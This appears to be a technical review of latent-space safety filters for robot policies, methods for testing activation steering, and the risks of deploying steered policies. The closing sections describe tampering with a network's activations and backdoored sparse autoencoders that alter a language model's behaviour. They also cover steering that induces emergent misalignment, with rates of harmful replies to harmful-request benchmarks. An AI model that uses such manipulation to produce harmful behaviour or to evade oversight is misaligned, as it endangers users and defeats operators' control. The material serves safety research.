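$$V(s)=\min\Bigl\{l(s),\;\max_a V(s')\Bigr\},$$

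where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The action with the highest $V(s')$ is the safest one, and always choosing it gives a safety policy. The filter predicts the state that would follow the task policy's proposed action. If its value is above a threshold $\epsilon$, the action goes through; otherwise the safety policy acts instead. In theory $\epsilon$ can be zero, but designers set it higher to allow for errors and delays.

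Suppose a system has three states. State A has a margin of 2, and the system can stay there or move to B. State B has a margin of 1 and leads only to C, which has a margin of −1 and no exit. The value of C is −1, so the value of B is $\min(1,-1)=-1$, although B is not itself a failure. The value of A is 2 because the system can stay there forever. If the policy proposes moving from A to B, a filter that checked only the margin of B would allow it. The reachability filter blocks the move because B's value is negative, and keeps the system in A.

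Learned versions add a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,l(z)+\gamma\min\Bigl\{l(z),\;\max_a V(z')\Bigr\}.$$

Without the discount, the equation can have several solutions. In the example, any value of A between −1 and 2 satisfies $V(A)=\min(2,\max(V(A),-1))$, whereas only 2 satisfies the discounted equation. The drawback is that the discount makes values too high in states that are still far from a failure they cannot avoid. The value of B becomes $1-2\gamma$, and a state with margin 1 that must reach C in $n$ steps has the value $1-2\gamma^n$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this value is positive seven steps before the failure, so the filter would detect the danger too late. With $\gamma=0.9999$, it stays negative up to about 6,900 steps before the failure.

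### The first latent safety filter

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, carried out reachability analysis inside a world model. Their margin function is a classifier trained on latent vectors from observations labelled safe or failed. The lead author spent about two and a half hours marking the frame at which each failure began in their 1,300 real-robot recordings. They then used reinforcement learning to train the value function and the safety policy on sequences generated by the world model, so this training required no further spills by the real robot.

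The first test used a simulated car that drives at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. The world model compressed an image and the car's heading into 544 numbers. This problem is small enough to solve exactly on a grid, and the learned value matched the sign of that solution in 97.6% of states. A version trained on the car's true position and heading matched it in 98.0%. The latent safety policy avoided a crash from 240 of 250 starting states in which one was avoidable.

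In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. It could touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against collisions would not have worked. The task policy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for lifting and a penalty for toppling. Over 50 episodes, the unfiltered policy toppled a red block in 36% and the filtered policy in 20%, while successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%. A competing filter, which blocked actions whose estimated risk of failure exceeded a set limit, was hard to tune. Lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced toppling only from 28% to 22%, but raised the share of unfinished episodes from 4% to 70%.

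The filter was also tested on a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model represented each camera image as 256 vectors of 384 numbers. Nakamura and colleagues trained one imitation policy on bad demonstrations, in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single Skittle. The filter did not hinder a second imitation policy, trained on good demonstrations, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it.

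The same filter still worked when Nakamura and colleagues changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The encoder probably encoded the new bags as similar to the Skittles bag, but the transition model had never learned how they move.

This filter does nothing until the last moment and then overrides the policy completely. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes smoother designs that make small corrections to the policy's action as the system approaches the boundary.

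### Imagined futures outside the training data

A world model's training data may not include the failure it is supposed to predict. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into a forbidden region that is missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car will suddenly jump to a safe place. The value function learns from such predictions, so it rates the approach to the region as safe.

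Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent vector and measures how much they disagree. Random noise should not count as disagreement. If every network predicts the same wide spread of outcomes, the environment is unpredictable but the networks have learned this correctly. UNISafe therefore takes the entropy (a measure of spread) of the combined prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. The remainder $u$ is zero when the networks agree exactly. The new margin is

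$$\tilde l=\min\{\,l(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon_u-u)\,\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant and $\epsilon_u$ is the highest acceptable disagreement. Too much disagreement now counts as a failure, and reachability analysis steers the system away from it in advance.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. They trained the task policy by reinforcement learning and ran it from 1,000 starting states.

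| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with noise counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe prevented more failures than the original filter, but it overrode the policy about five times as often. Counting noise as uncertainty made the filter so cautious that more than a quarter of episodes ended without a result. On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded motions that had toppled a Jenga tower, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than the original filter.

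### Constraints chosen at run time

The original filter's constraint is built into its value function, so a new constraint requires retraining. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a constraint with an image of the situation to avoid. A small network maps the latent vectors of the current scene and the image into a space where similar failures lie close together. The margin is the negative cosine similarity between the two mapped vectors, so it falls as the scene grows more similar to the image. During training, the method draws random images from the world model's recordings to use as constraints and learns a value function that takes the constraint as a second input.

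AnySafe kept the simulated car safe in 92.4% of the starting states from which failure was avoidable, about the same as a filter trained for one fixed obstacle (90.8%). Without the extra network, the figure was 83.6%. A person also used a real robot arm to sweep sweets across a table while the filter kept the sweets out of the region shown in the image. Agrawal and colleagues trained two fixed filters for comparison, each for a different region. Both missed a forbidden region that lay between those two, but AnySafe recognised it. The method only works for constraint images like those in the world model's training data, and it needs detailed labels to learn which scenes are similar.

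Designers who have equations face the same difficulty, because a reachability result applies only to the dynamics and constraints used to compute it. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave their value function the road's friction, the shape of its boundaries and the size of possible disturbances as extra inputs. They based it on an eight-variable vehicle model and used it on a full-scale car near the limit of its grip.

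### Predictions that are confidently wrong

Networks trained on the same recordings can agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery zone to the simulated car's environment that made the car 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The disagreement between UNISafe's networks barely changed, and the car crashed. Another adaptive filter, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), adjusts its threshold when the value function differs from its training target. The car crashed with this filter too, because the value and its target came from the same faulty world model and remained consistent.

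Cao and Bansal instead compare the world model's prediction with the next observation. At each step, they measure the distance $e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert$ between the latent vector inferred from the camera and the one predicted a step earlier. Recent errors determine a radius $q$, and the filter uses the lowest value within that radius of the next prediction:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\le q}V(z).$$

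For example, suppose the latent is one number with $V(z)=z$, and the filter requires a value above 0.15. If the model predicts 0.5 and recent errors give a radius of 0.1, the lowest value within that radius is 0.4, so the filter allows the action. If the errors grow and the radius rises to 0.4, the lowest value is 0.1 and the filter switches to the safety policy. The radius grows after an error exceeds it and can shrink while the predictions are accurate. A cap on the radius, set from earlier recordings, limits excess caution by keeping the search near the prediction, although some latent vectors within the cap may still not correspond to anything real.

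In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose at once and the filter turned the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also tested a simulated arm whose policy had learned from demonstrations to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Their filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When they gave the world model delayed images or the wrong time step, UNISafe had fewer failures than their filter but often stalled the robot. Their filter also left more episodes unfinished, partly because the imitation policy had never learned to resume a task after an interruption.

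The 480 hardware runs used recorded motions instead of a policy. The arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato towards a bin, and a miss counted as a failure. With delayed images, the best competing filter rescued half as many failed throws as the proposed filter. The search for the lowest value raised the computing time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps per second. However, the method cannot respond to an error before it appears in an observation.

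### Measuring excess caution

A low failure rate alone does not make a safety filter good, because a filter that refuses every action also prevents all the failures that actions cause. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) traces some excess caution to the encoder. If the encoder gives a safe and an unsafe situation the same latent vector, the filter cannot refuse an action in one and allow it in the other.

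Mootz and colleagues measure the overlap between safe and unsafe transitions by grouping transitions with similar latent vectors and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Suppose one cell holds eight safe and two unsafe transitions, and another holds twelve safe ones. The overlap is 8 out of 20, or 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the whole first cell to stop the two unsafe transitions, so it also refuses the eight safe ones. Mootz and colleagues prove that no filter of this kind can refuse a smaller share of the safe transitions than the overlap without accepting an unsafe one from the data.

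One experiment compared three filter designs on a simulated ball that had to roll through a maze with a randomly placed block. A planner chose how to push the ball by searching futures predicted by a world model trained on random actions. Each filter's threshold was set to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| Latent space used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
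| World model trained without safety labels | 96–97% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels added | 94–96% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but the ball hit a wall or the block in 48% of all episodes, compared with 7% for the filter with the separate encoder. The other two filters allowed even fewer collisions, largely because they stopped the ball before it reached most goals. The world model trained without safety labels barely represented the block. Mootz and colleagues tested pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter based on this world model never distinguished the two scenes, while the filter with the separate encoder did so in 86% of cases.

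The overlap depends on cell size. For the separate encoder, it was 52–54% with half as many latent cells and 37% with twice as many, so it is useful for comparing encoders but is not an absolute measure of caution. A trained classifier can also distinguish transitions within a cell, which is why the actual filter refused only 16% of safe actions. The results come from one maze and one type of world model.

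### Why a guarantee in latent space may not hold outside it

With exact reachability analysis, a system that starts outside the set of doomed states and follows the safety policy never fails. This proof applies to the dynamics the designer analysed, which in a latent filter are the world model's. The world model, classifier, value function and safety policy can all contain errors, so Nakamura and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for their filter.

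Their equation also averages over the possible futures that the world model predicts. If an action leads to a value of 1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2, the average is 0.6. The threshold in their block simulation is 0.4, so a filter that relied on this average would accept an action with a one-in-five chance of making failure unavoidable. They suggest using the worst of several sampled futures instead, which would make the filter more cautious.

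Even a perfect prediction of the next latent vector would not guarantee safety if the encoder maps different states to the same vector. Suppose two real states share a latent vector but have true safety values of 0.5 and −0.2. A certificate based on the first state would be wrong for the second. Mootz and colleagues describe two margins that would make the certificate valid for the real state, one for errors in the latent dynamics and one for the largest drop in safety between states that share a latent vector, which is 0.7 in this example. Calculating either margin requires the true state, which the robot does not have.

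Statistical guarantees are easier to obtain, but they cover less. UNISafe's calibration limits how often it flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not how many dangerous situations it misses. In the maze, the filters' 2% limit was an average over all unsafe actions recorded during random play. The filter built on the world model without safety labels met that limit but accepted 15% of the unsafe actions that involved the block. A planner may also propose such actions more often than they occur in random play.

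Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With their hardware settings, the bound is $45\%+17/T$ of the steps in a run of $T$ steps, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. For runs of up to 30 steps, or two seconds, the bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative. The proof also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration recordings, but the filter can break that assumption by making recovery movements that the recordings do not contain.

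## Testing whether the steering caused the change

Engineers can judge a safety filter by the failures it prevents and the tasks it interrupts. A report of successful steering towards a latent target usually combines three claims: the outcome improved, the policy's own behaviour changed, and the chosen internal state caused the change. A success rate alone cannot establish the last two. For example, an optimiser could fly a lander all the way to the ground, which would improve the outcome without any contribution from the policy. It could also slow the craft enough for the policy to take over and land it, but any other plan that slowed the craft might have worked just as well, whether or not it reached the latent target.

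| Claim | Comparison | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome improved | No intervention, from the same starting states | The frozen policy succeeds as often alone |
| The policy's own behaviour changed | The same intervention, followed by a trivial controller | The trivial controller succeeds as often |
| The chosen internal state was the cause | The same solver with a state-space target | The state-space target works as well |
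| The chosen internal state was the cause | Equal control effort without a latent target | The effort alone is enough |
| The chosen internal state was the cause | A random direction of equal size | Random directions work as well |
| The chosen internal state was the cause | Activations from a matched situation | The effect does not depend on what the situations share |

The last two comparisons apply to methods that edit activations, and the state-space target to methods that act through the environment.

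If the environment is random, some failures are bad luck, and episodes picked because they failed will tend to go better on a second attempt even without steering. In the study by Dong and colleagues, for example, the original lander policy often did better when run again. For the comparison with no intervention, the tester should therefore rerun the frozen policy as often as the steered one instead of reusing the recorded failure.

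### Reward before and after the handover

If the handover happens at step $h$, the total reward has two parts:

$$R=\underbrace{\sum_{t<h}r_t}_{\text{optimiser acts}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t\ge h}r_t}_{\text{policy acts}} .$$

The first lunar-lander rescue scored a total of 241 points. That could be 230 under the optimiser and 11 under the policy, or 41 under the optimiser and 200 under the policy. Only the second split would suggest that the policy contributed much to the rescue.

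The reward after the handover still depends on the craft's state when the policy takes over. A craft that is upright and barely moving just above the pad will earn the landing bonus under almost any controller. The tester can check this by repeating the plan but handing over to a trivial controller, such as one that keeps the engines off. If the craft still lands, the policy's actions were not needed. Moving the handover earlier, a few steps at a time, shows how much of the flight the policy can manage.

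Because the policy is frozen, a change in its behaviour can only mean that it keeps producing a different pattern of actions after the handover and that the outcome depends on those actions. A method that edits activations throughout an episode has no handover, but the tester can switch the edit off partway through and see whether the new behaviour continues.

### Isolating the internal state

In the comparison with a state-space target, the designer should choose the weights for the state variables in advance, because a target tuned over many trials has an unfair advantage over an untuned one.

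To match control effort, the tester records the latent plan's effort, $E=\sum_k\lVert u_k\rVert^2$. The solver searches for a plan that reduces speed and tilt over the same number of steps without exceeding $E$. Random plans with the same effort provide a lower baseline. If they rescue as many episodes as the latent target does, almost any disturbance would have helped.

Random directions in activation space are a weak control. In a layer with $d$ units, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$ with any given direction, which is 0.125 for 64 units and 0.016 for 4,096, so most of the push goes into directions that may not affect the behaviour. A stricter control is to shuffle the labels "success" and "failure" among the recorded runs and compute a steering vector from the shuffled sets, scaled to the same length as the real one. This vector lies among the directions in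 which the activations normally vary, but it has no systematic relation to success. The tester needs many such vectors, since the random probes that Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban varied widely. The probability that the real vector would do better than all of 99 shuffled ones by chance is 1%.

To test what the activations represent, the tester copies them from a run that shares the supposed feature but differs in other ways, then from a run in which the feature differs too, and compares the results. Mini and colleagues did this by varying the cheese's position in the maze from which they copied the activations.

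### Effects through a pathway the network does not normally use

An edit can pass the test against random directions and still work through a part of the network that is inactive in normal running. The argument comes from research on activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. To patch along a single unit direction $v$, the researcher changes the activation $z$ to

$$z'=z+\left(v^\top z_{\text{donor}}-v^\top z\right)v .$$

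*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units hold $(z_1,z_2,z_3)=(x,0,x)$, and the output is $0\cdot z_1+2z_2+1\cdot z_3=x$. The third unit carries the input to the output. The first also varies with the input, but it is causally disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning that it can change the output but is always zero.

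With an input of 1, a donor input of 5 and the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, the patch turns $(1,0,1)$ into $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2\times2+1=5$, the same as for an input of 5, but the third unit still holds 1. The disconnected unit determines the size of the change, and the dormant unit carries it to the output.

A feedback controller does the same calculation if it measures the strength of a feature along $v$ and adds enough of $v$ to reach a setpoint. The setpoint takes the place of the donor's strength. A fixed steering vector does not do this calculation, because its size doesn't depend on a measurement.

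Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The task was to complete sentences containing two names, one of them repeated, with the name that appeared only once. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it changes the output as desired. They applied it to the hidden units of a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. Patching along the trained direction reduced the model's average preference for the correct name, measured in log odds, by 46.7%. Copying all the layer's units instead increased the preference by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

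A direction trained on the residual stream, the vector that each layer passes to the next, removed 140.7% of the preference, reversing it on average. It still removed 127.5% without the ignored part. After further checks on the mechanism, Makelov and colleagues accept this direction as a faithful representation.

### The replies

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion", arguing that sound directions also fail the test. In the three-unit network, the direction $(0,0,1)$ selects the unit that carries the signal. Removing the part of it that lies in the ignored directions leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$, and patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

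This counterexample works only if the remaining part of the vector is left shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line that this part spans, which requires rescaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect the rescaling to increase the supposed illusion, but here it restores the full output of 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction and both remaining parts point along it. The test therefore cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in this small network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the output of the next matrix depends on up to 768 directions out of 3,072. Makelov and colleagues call the labels in their small network artificial, since rotating the coordinates can exchange the roles of the directions.

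Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the feed-forward layer flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a network often share a signal, so a part that consistently shifts half the log odds matters even if it seldom flips the answer. For a policy with continuous actions, the tester can avoid this dispute by measuring how much the command changes, because a thruster can respond to a shift too small to flip a choice between two words.

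Another criticism applies directly to steering. In an experiment on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only return the donor's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others. They add that a well-supported case of a dormant pathway would be an interesting discovery about the network. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

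Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of a learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. This comparison does not require agreement on what counts as an illusion. Copying the whole state involves no training, so its effect comes from the network. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect.

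A large effect can reflect the training objective more than the network. Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually trains a direction with an objective that keeps rewarding a larger effect. In one example with the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained direction had 8.5 times the effect of the whole state at the same word and layer. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared at the last state before the output, across fourteen language models.

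They recommend measuring the effect of the whole state first, then reporting the effect of the learned direction as a multiple of it. If the whole state has no clear effect but the learned direction does, the result is not evidence that the network uses that location. This check flags the feed-forward direction in GPT-2. It misses the direction in the three-unit network because that direction has the same effect as the whole state, so the check complements the test for disconnected parts.

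For a simple layered policy, the reference is easy to obtain, because copying a complete hidden layer from another state (the donor) makes the policy output the action it would have chosen in that state. An edit that moves the command further than this exceeds the network's own response to the donor's observation. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested copied activations in language models, not added steering vectors or control policies, so their numbers do not apply here.

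### What to measure

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Latent distance reached | Distance to the target at the handover, relative to the usual distance between successful episodes at the same stage |
| Task success | Share of all starting states, including those where the frozen policy already succeeds |
| Unintended changes | Fuel, duration, landing position, and success on tasks that the steering should leave alone |
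| Control effort | Sum of squared actions or activation changes, and the number of steered steps |
| Distance from normal activations | Distance to the nearest recorded activation, compared with the same distance for new, unsteered episodes |
| Transfer | Success from starting states that played no part in choosing the target, direction or strength |
| Tolerance | Success as noise increases and as the optimiser's values for mass and thrust become less accurate |

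Activations can leave their normal range even when every copied number comes from a normal run. Suppose normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such departures with three common ways of editing language models. They measured the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that would turn one cloud of points into another, and found that it was larger between edited and normal activations than between two samples of normal ones.

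Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if later layers ignore the difference, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or causes behaviour changes that appear only in other situations. The tester should therefore report the distance twice, once across the whole layer and once excluding the directions that the next layer ignores. If the second distance is large, the steered policy needs testing in more situations. Activations reached through the actuators need the same check, because the policy may rarely have visited those states in training.

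Gains on new tasks should be reported separately, because they can be smaller than gains on the task used to build the controller. For each disturbance, Hong and colleagues built the WA-LQR controller for Cosmos-Policy, a video generator adapted to robot data, on one task and used it on that task and four others. With a displaced camera, success rose by 27 percentage points on the original task and by an average of 10 on the others. The corresponding gains were 13 and 11 points with a displaced gripper, and 37 and 31 with noisy images. The gain was larger on the original task in all three cases, though each difference is uncertain because each original task had only 30 episodes per method.

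### How many trials

Four successes in four trials sound convincing. An exact two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so its lower limit is the success rate $p$ at which four straight successes would have a probability of 2.5%:

$$p^4=0.025,\qquad p=0.025^{1/4}\approx0.40 .$$

The true success rate could therefore be as low as 40%. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the situations of interest. If the episodes were hand-picked, the true rate could be even lower. For example, if a method works on one pair of episodes in five, a researcher who tries 20 pairs can expect four successes and could present only those.

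Standard errors understate the uncertainty when every trial succeeds. Hong and colleagues report one result as 100.0% ± 0.0%, because the usual formula, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives zero when the observed success rate $p$ is 1. For 30 successes in 30 trials, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 88% to 100%.

A paired design makes better use of the same number of trials. The tester draws many starting states by a rule fixed in advance and runs every method from each one. Each pair of runs also shares a random seed, the number that determines the simulator's noise. Suppose that 100 starting states give these invented results:

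| | State-space target lands | State-space target fails |
|---|---|---|
| Latent target lands | 68 | 12 |
| Latent target fails | 2 | 18 |

The latent target lands 80 times and the state-space target 70. If these were separate sets of episodes, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 22 percentage points, so the latent target might have no advantage. Pairing episodes by starting state removes the variation between easy and hard starts. The outcomes differ in only 14 pairs, and the latent target lands in 12 of them. If neither target were better, each would be equally likely to land in these 14 cases, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.3% of the time. With pairing, the 95% interval narrows to about 3 to 17 points.

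Four pairs cannot provide such evidence. Even if steering turned all four failures into successes, the result could be due to chance, since four fair coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

The starting states should include some from which the frozen policy already succeeds, because a test on failures alone can't show whether steering also causes crashes. The tester should count every state attempted, including those where the solver found no plan, and report the distribution of rewards as well as the average. If half the episodes score 240 and half score −115, the average is 62.5, although no episode scored close to that. The tester can calculate confidence intervals for these results by resampling the starting states, keeping all the runs from each state together.

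Even a thousand episodes of one policy provide evidence about only that policy, because training the same network again with another seed can produce different behaviour and a different latent space. A claim about policies trained by soft actor-critic, for example, requires testing several separately trained policies, with the target chosen by the same rule in each.

### The lunar-lander study under this plan

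Remman and colleagues provide good evidence that steering improved the outcome in individual cases. Their simulator has no noise, so a single run is enough to show that a plan turned a particular failure into a landing. But only two of their four switches were rescues, and even two successes in two fair trials would give a lower confidence limit of only 16% for the success rate.

The switch from landing to hovering gives the best evidence that the policy's own behaviour changed. It is still unclear whether it changed in the other three switches.

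The claim that the latent target caused the improvement has no independent support, because the study lacks the comparisons that would test it. The researchers could collect some of the missing evidence about the policy's own contribution without solving another optimisation problem. For each of the four existing plans, they could record the reward at the handover and repeat the flight with the engines off from that point.

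## What can go wrong when a steered policy is deployed

Control experiments can show that steering works in the situations the tester chose. A deployed policy will encounter other situations, and other people may gain access to its controls.

### Faults that remain in the weights

Steering does not remove the cause of a failure, because the frozen weights still map certain observations to bad actions. The failure can return when the operator switches steering off, when the trigger for steering misses a dangerous state, or when the robot encounters an untested situation.

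In *Latent Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) measured how far steering can hide a fault in a policy. They steered a policy trained with PPO to fly eight simulated four-rotor drones around obstacles. At each step, a classifier reads 30 activations in a hidden layer and flags the step if they resemble activations recorded shortly before collisions. After three flagged steps in a row, a second network predicts what the activations would be ten steps further along a path to a collision. The method writes part of this prediction into the layer, so the policy reacts as if the danger were closer and turns away earlier.

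The steering experiments used 2,600 arrangements of obstacles, drone starting points and goals, each of which led to at least one collision under the unsteered policy. Steering cut the total from 5,623 collisions to 583 and made 2,175 arrangements collision-free, but the other 425 still had collisions. Because the simulator was deterministic, switching steering off would bring back the collisions in the 2,175. The share of drones that reached their goals without a collision rose only from 58% to 64%. If each remaining collision involved at most two drones, about 30% of drones avoided collisions but never reached their goals, so the policy had faults that this steering did not address.

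Changes in activations may be an early sign that a fault is returning. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) compares steered and unsteered runs of vision-language-action models, which usually learn from demonstrations. In steered runs that failed, the activations either moved only part of the way towards those of successful runs or returned to the path of the unsteered failures.

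An operator also has to notice the problem in time. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), a person watched a robot whose navigation policy was built on a pretrained vision-language model, and started steering only after the robot had made a wrong choice or got stuck in a loop. The success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4% over about 40 trials, though the robot might have recovered in some of them by trying again without steering. The operator could wait for a mistake because a robot can stop after a wrong turn, but a drone about to hit a post has to be steered before the collision.

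Retraining can remove the original fault but introduce new ones. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) compares retraining with steering on a similar drone policy, also trained by reinforcement learning. The goal was for two groups of four drones to fly in square formations. The steering method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a list of features, few of them active at once, and then reconstructs the activations. At every step, a small steering policy trained with PPO multiplies selected features by a gain and adds an offset.

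| Policy | Formation error | Episodes without a collision | Drones that reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, unsteered | 0.280 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.199 | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| Steered with offsets only | 0.096 | 76.4% | 81.4% |
| Steered with gains and offsets | 0.086 | 98.5% | 99.4% |

Fine-tuning improved the formation but damaged the policy's existing navigation skills. It used the same reward and number of training steps as steering, and a training method designed to preserve old skills might have lost less. Freezing the weights doesn't preserve old skills either, since steering with offsets alone (third row) caused more collisions than fine-tuning. The original task therefore needs to be retested after either fine-tuning or steering.

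### Steering towards failure

An optimiser that can steer a policy to success can also make it fail, as happened in the reversed lunar-lander switches. The lander method adds little danger, because someone who controls the engines can crash the craft without the policy's weights or a model of the environment. Anyone with write access to the running network can change its hidden activations, and any user of a remote service that accepts a latent input can change that input.

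Das and colleagues also steered their drones away from surveillance cameras, which were not part of the policy's original training. Steering reduced the number of times a camera had a drone in view from about 3,597 to 1,151 per episode, and 96.5% of episodes remained free of collisions. Avoiding cameras can be useful or harmful, depending on who operates the drones.

Checking the weight file will not reveal an unauthorised edit, because the weights don't change. For a deterministic policy, an operator can run an untouched copy on the recorded observations and compare its actions with those the robot took. Any difference that the authorised steering does not explain is a sign of interference. The main defence is to restrict who can write activations, set latent inputs or change targets. Designers should also check where their tools come from, since *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers,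 Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that a corrupted sparse autoencoder can alter a language model's behaviour without changing the model's weights.

### Effects on behaviour nobody targeted

Different behaviours often depend on the same activations. In the collision-avoidance experiment, some of the 30 activations encoded the drone's own motion, and the best version of the method edited only those for neighbours and obstacles. When Das and colleagues edited all 30, the drones had 67,951 collisions, about twelve times as many as without steering.

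Language models have many more behaviours that steering can disturb. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models and scored 67 behaviours, such as concision and refusal. They found a statistically significant side effect in 33% to 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, whereas steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

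A common precaution is to check whether two steering vectors point in similar directions, but their similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, partly because the effects are not symmetrical. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. The vectors' similarity is the same either way, so it can't predict both results. Ong and colleagues forecast side effects better by estimating how a change spreads through later layers and reading the result with linear probes. For the major side effects it flagged, this method correctly predicted an increase or a decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, without any trial steering.

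The most serious side effects appeared in a study of emergent misalignment, which occurs when training a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector can have the same effect. They fine-tuned copies of six instruction-following models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. They then ran each original model and its copy on the requests alone and averaged the differences between their activations.

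They added this average difference, multiplied by three, to two to four middle layers of the original model. They steered the model while it read a request and for the next three steps of generation. They tested it on two sets of harmful requests, 313 from StrongREJECT and 300 from HEx-PHI. A reply counted as misaligned if another language model judged it harmful and coherent. Each cell gives the percentage of misaligned replies for StrongREJECT, then for HEx-PHI.

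| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 / 0.3 | 11.5 / 21.7 | 18.2 / 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 / 0.0 | 13.4 / 26.3 | 19.8 / 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 19.8 / 28.7 | 23.3 / 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6 / 4.3 | 21.7 / 32.7 | 57.5 / 62.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 / 2.7 | 1.9 / 6.7 | 11.2 / 15.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 / 4.3 | 0.6 / 8.0 | 20.4 / 34.0 |

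Steering produced more misaligned replies than fine-tuning in every comparison. As a control, Cao and colleagues built a vector from secure code in the same way as the insecure-code vector and added it to Qwen3.5-27B. The model gave no misaligned replies, and almost all its replies were coherent. The researchers did not rescale the secure-code vector to the length of the insecure-code vector, so weaker steering may explain part of the difference between their results.

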